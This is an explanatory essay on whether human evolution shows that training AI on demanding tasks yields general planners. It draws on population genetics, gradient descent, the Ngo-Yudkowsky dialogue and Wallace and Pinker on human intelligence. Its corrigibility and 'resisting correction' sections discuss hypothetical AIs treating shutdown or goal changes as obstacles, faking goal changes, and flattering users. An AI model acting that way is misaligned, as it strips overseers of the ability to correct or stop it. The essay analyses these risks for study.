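# Human evolution as evidence that narrow training produces general planning

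## Natural selection, neural network training and planning

Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as evidence about what AI training will produce. For millions of years, our ancestors' reproduction depended on foraging, toolmaking, raising children and dealing with rivals and allies, yet humans now prove theorems and fly spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, infer that training an AI to be competent at demanding tasks will by default make it a general planner too. This inference draws on biology, computer science and psychology.

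### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection happens in a population when its members differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they have, and offspring resemble their parents. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions in roughly this form in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists them with the exceptions that philosophers have found since.

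In a hypothetical population of wild cats that live on mice, more kittens are born than the mice can feed, so many die before they breed. A few cats carry a gene variant that sharpens their hearing. They miss fewer mice, starve less often and raise slightly more kittens, many of which inherit the variant. Over many generations the variant spreads through the population until nearly every cat hears well, although no individual cat has evolved.

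A standard model from population genetics puts numbers on this. Each cat carries two copies of the gene. Let p be the new variant's share of all the copies in the population, and q = 1 − p the share of the old version. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ stand for the relative number of young that cats leave when they carry two, one or no copies of the new variant. Its share in the next generation is then

p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

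The denominator is the total contribution of all the cats, and the numerator is the new variant's part of that total. Suppose cats with two copies of the variant have 10% more young than cats with none, cats with one copy have 5% more, and the variant starts at a share of 10%. After one generation its share is about 10.4%, a change too small for an observer to notice. At the same rates, its share passes 90% after a little over ninety generations.

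One can think of natural selection as a search through possible designs for a cat. The biologist T. Ryan Gregory, in *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), divides it into two steps. First, copying errors in DNA (mutations) and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction produce new variants, whether or not they are useful. A mutation for sharper hearing, for example, is no more likely in cats that need it. Differences in survival and reproduction then sort the variants non-randomly. Most mutations don't affect reproduction, and most of those that do are harmful. The few helpful ones accumulate, which is how undirected mutations can produce something as intricate as an eye.

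Natural selection has no foresight, because a variant spreads by doing better than the alternatives here and now. Selection cannot spread a trait because it will be useful in a thousand years. It also doesn't reliably reach the best possible design, since every change has to start from the animal that already exists.

### Fitness

The w values above are fitnesses. Gregory's simplest definition of fitness is the total or relative reproductive output of an organism with a given set of genes. Critics have long complained that this makes "the fittest leave the most offspring" an empty statement. Many philosophers therefore define fitness as a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* discusses the difficulties with this proposal at length. Under this definition, a sharp-eared cat killed by lightning before breeding was still fit, even though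 it left no offspring.

A cat that never breeds passes on none of her genes, so only the cats that bred shaped the ears and brains of later cats. In this sense, fitness is a measure of past success. The page *adaptation executors* on the discussion site LessWrong describes evolution as a "historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce".

So a cat need not aim at fitness. A hungry cat wants the mouse, and presumably has no concept of descendants. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, warn against confusing what selection favours with what an animal seeks. They accept that some parts of an animal's psychology seek goals, in that feedback steers behaviour until the world matches a state the brain represents, but they reject the assumption that the animal's goal must be to spread its genes. Selection shaped the animal's psychology under past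 conditions, which is why a house cat with a full bowl will still stalk a piece of string. An essay on the site Read the Sequences gives the example of human taste buds, which suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit but now operate in one where chocolate is cheap.

### The human lineage in dates

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* that the human and chimpanzee lineages split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Estimates from other methods, collected in the review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, range from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago. The more recent dates are based on archaeology and fossils, and new finds tend to make them older.

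| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | about 6 million years ago |
| First stone tools | about 3.3 million years ago (Lomekwi, Kenya, which some archaeologists dispute); at least 2.6 million for the Oldowan tools that nearly all accept |
| First handaxes | about 1.8 million years ago |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago |
| First farming | about 12,000 years ago |
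| First human spaceflight | 1961 |

Assuming 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations separate living people from the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, and fewer than 500 separate them from the first farmers.

### How people train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training means finding good values for these numbers. *NN I*, a set of Boston University course notes, describes the usual method. It starts with a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing and is chosen to vary smoothly with the parameters. Gradient descent then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves each one a small step that way, and repeats.

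A network with only one parameter, w, can be trained to predict how far a mouse will run: distance = w × seconds. At the start w is 1. In the training example, a mouse ran 6 metres in 2 seconds. The network's output is 2 metres, which is 4 too few, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller error. With a step size of 0.05, w goes up by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 metres and the squared error falls to 5.76. One more step takes w to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.1. Further steps bring w closer and closer to 3, the mouse's speed in metres per second, although nobody entered that speed.

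Training a real network applies the same step to all its parameters at once. In the classic teaching example, used in 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, the inputs are the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, and training adjusts the weights until the network names the right digit. Layers of an image network may come to respond to edges, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field for policymakers, explains that networks develop these features during training and programmers do not code them by hand.

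Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be a word or part of one). Given the text "the cat missed the", the network outputs a probability for every possible next word. If the next word is "mouse" and the network gave it a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

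Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or an automatic check grades it, and training makes highly graded outputs more probable and poorly graded ones less so. Unlike next-word prediction, this method supplies only a score, not the right answer. The grades may reflect what people prefer, or whether code works or a sum is correct. In a long task, the grade may arrive only after hundreds of steps, and the algorithm then has to spread credit or blame over all of them.

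### What the two processes have in common

Natural selection and network training both repeatedly change a system according to its results, and nobody writes the system's inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted" in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Resources for Chapter 2*. The parallel is loose in places. For instance, gradient descent computes the direction of each change, while mutation is undirected, and selection acts on a small genome from which each brain must develop and learn afresh.

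The outer process and the thing it produces can also have different aims, or one of them can have no aim. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted fame, promotion and scientific progress. They didn't search through chess moves themselves; the machine did that, without wanting them to become famous.

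### Reflex, habit and planning

A cat pounces on a mouse from a kitchen doorway and misses. The mouse escapes through a gap beside the stove. What the cat does the next evening depends on the process that produced the pounce.

The cat's pounce could be a fixed reflex, set off by any small moving shape. If so, the cat will pounce on the next mouse from the same doorway, and that mouse will escape through the same gap. Such a reflex can be very good, because selection may have tuned it over thousands of generations, but a failed pounce doesn't change it in this cat. It is corrected only across generations, as cats with worse reflexes raise fewer kittens.

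Alternatively, the cat may form habits from reward. If pouncing from the doorway has mostly failed and pouncing from beside the stove has mostly worked, then over a few weeks the cat starts waiting beside the stove. Reinforcement learning in machines works the same way and takes its name from the psychology of animal learning. The cat doesn't need to know why the stove is a good place to wait. If the householder plugs the gap and the mice switch to one under the fridge, the cat will keep waiting by the stove until repeated failures end the habit.

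Planning needs a model of the world, which for the cat means some internal representation of where the gaps are, how fast a mouse runs and how far a cat can leap. With this model, the cat can compare actions before trying them. It predicts that the mouse would reach the gap before a leap from the doorway landed, but would run towards a cat waiting beside the stove, so it goes to the stove. If it sees the householder plug the gap, it can move to the fridge that evening, without first failing to catch a mouse at the stove.

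This suggests a way of telling habit from planning in practice: change the world so that the old behaviour no longer pays, let the animal see the change, and check whether it adjusts before any new success or failure has had time to retrain it. (How a real cat would do is a question for experiment. The kitchen cat is an invention, and real animals probably mix all of these.)

*The Road to Wanting* describes the change from reflex to planning as gradual, with even a little imagination being useful. It also says that planning is useful mainly because it works in unfamiliar situations. For example, a driver who has learned the street map can work out routes between places he has never driven between before, while one who has memorised a list of turns ("sharp left at the gas station") knows only that route.

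### Generalisation, transfer and search

Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not part of the training. A cat that learned to hunt on grey mice and also catches brown ones has generalised. In a written dialogue with fellow AI researcher Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that drives red cars very well. He argued that nobody could build it without the basic ability to drive blue cars, because the two problems have too much in common.

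Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. For example, practice on mice might help a cat catch birds, which one could test by comparing it with a similar cat that had never hunted. No sharp line separates a new case of an old task from a new kind of task. Some examples are easy to classify, but catching birds after practising on mice is harder. General planning is an extreme case of transfer, in which planning also works in fields the planner was never selected or trained for.

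Outcome-directed search is any process that finds actions because of the results they lead to. In the dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky described the underlying problem as a search for an input that gets a high score, where one function turns each input into a result and another scores the result. For the planning cat, the inputs are the possible pounces, its model of the kitchen predicts the result of each, and the score is high when the mouse ends up under its paws. Yudkowsky usually calls this kind of search "consequentialism", a use unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. The term also covers habit learning, which finds actions because of their results but has to wait for those results to happen, while a planner can act on predicted ones.

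### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) introduced the word to the research literature, describing a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". According to Arbital's *Corrigibility*, a corrigible AI lets people suspend it or switch it off, even though an AI that is switched off can no longer pursue its goals. It also lets them rewrite its goals, and does not fake the change while keeping the old goals hidden.

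*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons developers might want such corrections. They may have specified the goal badly. For example, an AI whose goal is to give answers that users approve of can end up flattering them. The goal may have been fine, but the AI may have generalised wrongly from its training examples to new situations. Or the developers may change their minds, perhaps because the AI has helped them think better about ethics. The paper calls a goal, rather than a whole system, corrigible if it allows changes that people request "through designated channels", which is narrower than letting anyone rewrite the AI.

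## The argument and its premises

### Handaxes and nuclear power

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo thought developers might build AIs that understand the world far better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. For example, he expected an AI trained only to prove theorems to become far better at proofs than any human without acquiring goals about the real world.

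Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much theorem-proving has in common with other tasks. He argued that people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to chip handaxes and deal with other people, and that anyone who knew what that reasoning consisted of would find it more plausible that an AI trained on proofs could also chip handaxes and manipulate people. He had made a similar point years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many fields. Humans can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" comparable to the visual cortex for sight or the cerebellar cortex, which helps to control movement.

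Yudkowsky and Ngo each found some support in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than Yudkowsky had predicted even while arguing with Hanson. But Ngo pointed out that it could do many reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 combined a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, so it was a poor guide to what a system that reasoned more deeply would do.

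On the second day Ngo suggested a way to estimate the danger. Take an AI that developers train to design molecular machines, and ask how much extra reward it would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If modelling people earns little, training presumably does little to produce it. Yudkowsky answered that human abilities did not arise like that. Our ancestors did not reach nuclear power "by getting a bunch of fitness from nuclear power plants". They got fitness from chipping handaxes and scheming against each other, and the genes that helped with those tasks also build power plants. (Ngo thought this held only because a small genome forces every generation to learn afresh.)

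Yudkowsky also sketched how it might have happened. Perhaps sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes "or whatever" first made our ancestors somewhat cleverer. At some point, outwitting other people became especially advantageous. That favoured the ability to model other minds, which our ancestors could then use to think about their own thinking, and this made their intelligence more general. In this account, the environment and the score stayed the same throughout. The sketch describes how limited tasks could have produced general ability, but Yudkowsky gave no evidence that events took this course.

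Soares used rocket engineering to make this argument in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans did not need "many generations of killing off the least-successful rocket engineers" before they landed on the Moon. The landing came eight years, or a third of a generation, after the first human spaceflight, which was too soon for such selection. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, that humans now fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

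Supporters and critics of the argument agree that people can do things their ancestors never needed to do to reproduce, but they disagree about why people can do them and whether the same cause operates when developers train an AI.

### Why planning might evolve

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take up the biological half of that question by asking why natural selection keeps producing "wantlike" behaviour. As they explain in *Learning to Want*, an AI wants an outcome in this sense if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changed circumstances, whether or not it has feelings.

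A thermostat does a very simple version of this. It turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F, which keeps a house within that range in most weather. But it cannot predict or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running.

Their next example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a dead cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the burrow, and then pulls it inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could make her repeat this forty times. The story became a well-known illustration of mindless routine.

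Yudkowsky and Soares include a detail that a popular retelling left out. In another colony of the same species, Fabre found a wasp that seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. They caution that nobody can tell from her neurons what she was doing. She may have learned from failure or followed a slightly less rigid rule, and it would be strange if two colonies of one species differed much in intelligence. The anecdote illustrates the difference between following a script and adjusting to results, but it is weak evidence about how wasps think.

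Yudkowsky and Soares then compare spiders with beavers. A spider may have about fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, so its web-building is probably close to a fixed recipe. A beaver has a far larger brain, part of which processes space, and might treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work. If the first twigs it fetches are rotten and snap, it could learn to expect similar twigs to snap and look for different ones. They call this speculation, and expect that experts would credit beavers with more.

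Their claim that even a little planning is useful matters more to the argument, because natural selection cannot favour the early stages of an ability that is useful only once fully developed. They argue that if levels of flexibility between a spider's and a human's were useless, mice would have kept spider-sized brains, which need less energy. This suggests that moderately large brains are useful enough to justify the energy they use, but it doesn't show that planning is the reason, since a mouse could also use the extra neurons for smell, memory or finer control of its paws.

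### One method for many subproblems

Ngo asked why, of all the AI systems that gradient descent could produce and that would score well in training, we should expect the general, searching kind. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how strongly the training optimizes for performance, and that many systems trained by gradient descent are not like this. But some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems, which a system can solve either separately or with a few patterns that fit together and work on all of them. He argued that many kinds of search will find the shared patterns first. Presumably this is because a small improvement in a shared pattern helps with many subproblems at once, whereas an improvement in a separate solution helps with only one.

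The entry *General intelligence* on Arbital, a reference site with many pages on AI alignment, gives an example of what such shared work could look like. Captaining a ship, forging metal and fighting with a spear would have seemed like quite different skills to an ancient Greek, but someone who knows a little neuroscience might notice that all three involve breaking a long task into stages and substages, and correcting movements as errors appear. A brain that got better at both would get better at all three trades, and at others that nobody had yet invented. The entry describes this as hugely oversimplified, and nobody has a full list of the shared subproblems. In his 2022 post, Soares makes the related claim that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as the same arithmetic applies whatever one is counting.

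Yudkowsky compares driving red cars with driving blue cars to illustrate how close two abilities are when they share most of their subproblems. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* explains what "close" means. The simplest way to drive a blue car also works for a red one, an AI that can drive blue cars needs little or no extra learning to drive red ones, and a designer who wanted it to drive only blue cars would have to add something to stop it from driving red ones. An AI that can drive any blue car must already cope with roads it has never seen, and red cars use the same roads, so it doesn't need a new ability just because the red cars will go to different places.

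The car comparison explains what it means for tasks to be close, but not which real tasks are close. People disagree about whether an AI that is superb at designing cars would be nearly able to design aircraft, prove theorems or understand human psychology. Some tasks clearly have specialised solutions. Nobody needs general intelligence to play noughts and crosses, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at Go, could not drive a car. *General intelligence* notes that some people had seriously but wrongly predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI.

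In the dialogue, Yudkowsky considered whether an AI with only specialised abilities could build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams. He doubted it, partly because no animal has evolved the instincts to find iron ore, make charcoal and smelt the metal in a clay furnace, even though iron claws would be useful to many predators. But he conceded that AIs play chess and animals don't, so the limits of animal instinct are an unreliable guide to the limits of specialised AI. Ngo added that some things, such as wheels, are easy for engineers but hard for evolution, and that human helpers might fill the gaps in a less general AI's abilities.

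Yudkowsky thinks that people who don't know which subproblems two tasks share tend to overestimate the distance between the tasks. They can see that a ship differs from a forge, but not the mental work that the two have in common. Ngo answered that ignorance can also lead people to underestimate the distance. People who don't know how separate abilities work tend to lump them together because humans happen to have them all. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example of someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them, and who might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Both biases are plausible, but they don't establish how far theorem-proving is from manipulating people.

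### Counting routes

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a driver with a street map shows why a shared method can require much less learning than separate solutions. They give no figures, so the ones here are added. In a town with n places, a driver who memorises a list of turns for every trip needs n(n − 1) lists, because each place has n − 1 possible destinations and the return trip needs its own list. Five places take 20 lists, ten take 90 and fifty take 2,450. Adding a fifty-first place means learning another 100.

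Suppose roads connect each of the fifty places directly to four others. The town then has 100 stretches of road, since each stretch joins two places. A driver who knows those stretches and has a procedure for finding a path through them can make all 2,450 trips. The fifty-first place adds only a few stretches to the map.

The map-learner also gets more from the same amount of practice. Say that each driver makes 200 different trips, which use an average of five stretches of road each. The memoriser can now make 200 of the 2,450 trips, or about 8%. The map-learner has driven 1,000 stretches, an average of ten times over each of the 100, and so has probably seen nearly all of them. This driver is therefore prepared for most of the trips that neither has ever made. If the council then closes one stretch of road, the map needs one correction, whereas about 120 of the 2,450 complete lists of turns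 stop working.

Memorising is still better in some conditions. A commuter who drives only between home and work needs two lists, and learning the whole town would be a waste. Memory may be plentiful, as it is for a computer that can easily store 2,450 routes, or there may be too little time to work out a path, as when a driver has half a second to choose a lane. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on the supplement page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that the driver who memorises may well be faster on her own routes.

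Some solutions fall between memorising every route and planning. A driver could memorise only the way from each place to the town hall and back. These 98 lists would serve every pair of places without any planning, though many trips would involve detours. So the growth of n(n − 1) counts strongly against learning every case separately, but less strongly in favour of planning, because a search may find a simple rule of thumb that scores well enough.

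### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in conversations, analogies and examples, not as a formal proof. One can reconstruct it as follows.

1. The ancestral tasks, meaning those on which our ancestors' reproduction depended, were limited.
2. Selection on those tasks nevertheless produced general planning in humans.
3. The cause was a combination of hard tasks and a simple search that kept whatever worked, not something peculiar to biology.
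4. Training a neural network on demanding tasks is similar in the relevant respects.
5. General planning brings outcome-directed behaviour that resists correction.

The conclusion is that training an AI to be competent at demanding tasks will by default produce a general planner that is hard to correct.

The first premise is that our ancestors were trained on a narrow range of tasks. Yudkowsky describes them as "grinding the same loss function on the same savannah", and reproduction is indeed a single score. But a single score can depend on many different abilities, as a company's profit does, so this doesn't show that the tasks were few. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Yudkowsky claims only that there is little outward sign that natural selection made humans more general than chimpanzees by training them on a much wider range of environments. That could be true even if both species faced a wide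 range of environments.

How much the fourth premise has to establish depends on the third, which is about what caused general planning. If the cause was hard tasks and a search that makes small improvements, network training has both. If general planning also needed a small genome, or culture, which Ngo asked about in the dialogue, a network might do equally hard tasks without becoming a general planner. Similarities between evolution and gradient descent cannot settle this until we know which features of human evolution mattered.

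### From planning to resisting correction

The first four premises would lead only to a very capable AI. The danger comes from the fifth, which Soares defends in the essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Large engineering projects take a long time and go wrong in ways that nobody can list beforehand. An AI that builds a bridge over two years will meet late suppliers, floods and faulty steel. If each surprise made it pursue a different goal, it would rarely finish the bridge. To succeed reliably, it has to notice the problem, work around it and return to the original aim. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

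He offers humans as support. People go on looking for a good meal after they have hunted one prey animal to extinction, and they wouldn't eat nearly so well if they gave up each time. He makes no claim about what an AI would feel, and expects the details of human emotion not to recur in it. (Ngo gave those details more weight, and thought that human ambition came largely from evolved drives.)

An order to stop work also prevents the bridge from being finished, so a system that is good at getting round obstacles may treat the order as another one. In his notes on the dialogue, Soares compared a good plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target and needs ways to refocus in fog and get round mirrors in its path. In the analogy, shutting an AI down scatters the beam, and changing its goal puts up a mirror. Developers want the AI to correct for every disturbance except these two. Yudkowsky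 endorsed the analogy.

Soares says that the link between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological to him. That is fair given his behavioural definition of wanting as reaching an outcome despite obstacles. Resistance to shutdown is a further claim, because a human builder can persist through floods and trouble with suppliers and still stop work when the client cancels the job. Yudkowsky adds that attempts to give an AI this willingness to stop have failed. He describes a workshop at which a roomful of people tried for several days to specify a system that would let its operators shut it down but would not steer them into doing so. Every proposal failed. These failures are evidence that the problem is hard, though they concern idealised agents that the participants designed on paper, not agents produced by training.

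### A default, with a possible exception

Yudkowsky accepted that narrow AI is possible in principle. When Ngo summarised him as holding that an AI able to solve difficult tasks "will need" a general search, he objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He agreed that someone could in principle build a driver of red cars that is totally incapable of driving blue ones, but said that the first red-car driver gradient descent finds is liable to drive blue cars too. He made the same correction to Ngo's written summaries, adding "by default" more than once. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but worried that nobody has the textbook and that easier methods will arrive first.

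The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a stricter and less careful view than Yudkowsky's, that it is "not possible" to keep an AI's ability to engineer nanotechnology while removing its ability to deceive. A single specialised AI that did the engineering without being able to deceive would refute that view. Yudkowsky's version is more defensible but harder to test, because such an AI would count only somewhat against it, and how much would depend on whether its developers had taken special trouble to keep it specialised.

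Yudkowsky also said that the result depends partly on how the task is learned. When Ngo wrote that he saw a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world, Yudkowsky commented that the connection exists just as much for handaxes, if one happens to learn to chip them "in a very general way". Someone who learned to chip them by a fixed sequence of blows would not learn general planning from it.

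He most readily allowed an exception for theorem-proving. He imagined that aliens would save the world in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory. One might then try to build what he called a shallow mind, which would memorise a great many patterns in proofs by practising against itself and combine them with a very deep search, but would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his picture of intelligence did not rule it out. The AI wouldn't need to explain itself to people, because a program can check the proof.

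The exception is only partial, for two reasons. Yudkowsky still expected that an AI good enough at proofs could generalise to dangerous abilities, only more slowly and at a higher level of skill, especially if its designers kept the search separate from the memorised patterns. He also did not think the exception would extend to science. People have to read and judge a scientific result, so the AI's output must influence human minds. Forming hypotheses about the real world gives the AI a reason to model it. Designing an experiment is itself planning, since it involves looking for a set-up whose results will distinguish one hypothesis from another. Ngo replied that each of these requirements comes in degrees. An AI that studied data from a particle collider, for example, might need very little of what it takes to run a company. Yudkowsky granted that analysing data the AI had no part in producing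 would be safer than active science, but he could think of no use for such an AI that would be enough to protect the world.

### Other arguments that cite evolution

Three other claims about AI also appeal to human evolution, and the same authors often make them side by side. They need different evidence.

The best-known argument from human evolution is that humans do not pursue genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented condoms. Soares uses this in his 2022 post to argue that an AI may not adopt the goal for which its developers trained it, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, predicts that it will steer towards something pointless and alien. That argument is about which goals an AI ends up with, whereas the argument from narrow tasks is about whether it becomes a general planner, and one can accept either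 without the other. A chess program does not become a general planner because its goal is badly specified, and an AI with exactly the goal its developers intended could still be a general planner with some reason to resist people who wanted to change that goal. The two arguments reinforce each other, because resistance to correction does the most harm when the goal is wrong. Soares himself treats the goal as a "free parameter", meaning that good thinking does not determine it.

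A second claim is that AI progress will be abrupt. Soares argues in the same post that measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo carried began to rise sharply once humans appeared. Hanson disagrees in *Debating Yudkowsky*, writing that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their ability to do so grow faster. This dispute is about speed, and the premises above would all still hold if general planning emerged from limited training over thirty years in steps too small to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves maintain that planning was useful to animals in small amounts.

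Finally, some people cite evolution to show that human-level AI is possible. A process without foresight produced human brains out of ordinary matter, so nothing in physics forbids a machine with the same abilities. This argument depends only on the existence of human brains, so it would be unaffected if our ancestors had faced a wide range of tasks. In that case, the first premise of the argument from narrow tasks would be false.

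## Were the ancestral tasks narrow?

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, noticed that people can do more than our ancestors needed to. He noticed this more than a century before anyone applied it to AI, and he thought it showed that natural selection could not have produced the human mind.

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace started from a principle he shared with Darwin, that selection can enlarge an organ only while the enlargement helps its owner. Selection therefore cannot build an ability for later use. Wallace then compared skulls. On a scale where the brains of great apes were 10, he put those of the peoples he called savages at 26 and those of Europeans at 32. The few prehistoric skulls then known were also close to modern ones in size.

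Wallace took brain size as a measure of mental power, so he thought that foragers had almost the mental capacity of a philosopher but hardly used it. In his view, their hunting showed no more ingenuity than that of wolf packs, or of the jaguar, which he said drops saliva into the water to attract fish. The forager's brain therefore seemed to him "prepared in advance" for civilisation. Since natural selection cannot do this, Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders guide the evolution of cattle.

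Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Wallace that ancestral life required little abstract thought and that human abilities go far beyond what it required. Unlike him, they think selection can produce abilities beyond those it rewards. But Wallace's low opinion of foragers, which was tied to the racial rankings of his time, was also open to challenge.

### Wright's reply

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright challenged both parts of the argument in a review the same year, *Limits of Natural Selection*. He accepted that a forager's brain can do more than the forager needs, but denied that the brain is therefore larger than it needs to be. The extra abilities might be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable". For example, many animals feed by suction, which works on the same physical principle as a pump, but nobody would say that nature gave them a gift for engineering in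 advance.

Wright also thought Wallace had underestimated the brain power foragers need by overlooking language. An animal that sees dark clouds may expect rain. A speaker thinking of rain must go the other way, from the idea to a sign that will suggest it to someone else. Wright suspected that even the simplest use of language takes more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else. Since nobody knew how much it takes, nobody could tell whether foragers had any to spare. He thought philosophers mostly use the same faculties as foragers, but more persistently and with the help of what civilisation has handed down.

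Wright's two answers have different consequences for the argument about AI. If abstract thought is a by-product of simpler skills, limited tasks can produce general ability. If foraging life already demanded most of the mental abilities a philosopher has, the tasks were not so limited. Wright showed that Wallace's conclusion did not follow, but he had little evidence about which answer was right.

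### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker returned to Wallace's puzzle in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), arguing mainly that foraging is much more demanding than Wallace thought. John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" in 1987 for a way of life based on cooperation and reasoning about causes.

Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey animals evolve speed, armour and camouflage, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve sharper teeth or livers that break the poisons down, and each side keeps adapting to the other over many generations. People can get round such defences within a lifetime by working out a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, and sharing it with the rest of the group. The prey or the plant can respond only by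 evolving, which takes far longer.

In this contest a new method has an advantage because the prey has had no time to evolve a defence. So if Pinker is right, selection favoured people who could find methods their ancestors had never used. They found these methods using mental models of the world, built on an intuitive understanding of objects, living things and other people's beliefs and desires. Finding methods this way is planning in the sense used here. Language made planning more valuable, because a person who explains how to fish still knows how, and can expect favours in return.

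Pinker points to the wide range of places where humans live. The Inuit may have evolved a body shape that suits the cold, but they depend much more on parkas, kayaks and harpoons. He also cites the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's data on food production in hunter-gatherer societies. Until they are 18, males in these societies eat more calories than they bring home. Their output peaks at 32, stays high until about 45 and then declines gently until 65. A hunter who relied mainly on instinct would not need such a long apprenticeship.

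### Smoking out an armadillo

Pinker's most detailed example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. An armadillo's burrow lies a few feet below the surface, can be many yards long, and has more than one entrance. The hunters look for a cloud of insects that gathers only at burrows in use. At the entrance they light crusty material from an old termite nest, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and they fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which the hunters seal with earth. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for the armadillo and dig.

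On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man tore down a large vine, tied a knot in the end and pushed it into the burrow as far as it would go, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others listened and marked the spot. He broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first try, dead from the smoke.

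Hunters with only a fixed routine would have kept digging holes. These men reasoned that a vine pushed into the tunnel would follow its unseen course, that a noise at the vine's far end would show where the tunnel led, and that the vine would be as long above ground as below. This knowledge isn't specific to armadillos, and people can also use it to build a shelter or find a leak.

Pinker says that the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest, but we can't tell from the story which parts they improvised. They might have learned the vine trick from others. Some anthropologists speak of a "cultural niche" instead, because they think people mostly inherit such methods and rarely work them out. The Yanomamö are also modern people, who farm as well as hunt. Their hunting shows how much planning can help people who are already good at it, but it is weaker evidence about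 what selection favored a million years ago.

### From tunnels to abstractions

Finding armadillos does not obviously require a mind that can learn algebra. Pinker's first response is that people are bad at abstract thought until someone teaches them. In most times and places they have had number words only for "one", "two" and "many", and their intuitive physics resembles a medieval theory more than Newton's. Still, some people invented modern science, and the rest can learn it.

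Pinker explains this by the reuse of concrete concepts, which he calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred and that a light went from green to red. The same inferences apply each time: the messenger is now in Istanbul and was not before, and Fred now owns the inheritance and did not before. Concepts of force are reused too. "Rose forced the door open" implies that the door would otherwise have stayed shut, and "Rose forced Sadie to go" implies that Sadie would otherwise have stayed. Pinker argues that a position in space behaves like the value of a variable and a force behaves like a cause, and that someone who can reason about variables and causes has the basic elements of science.

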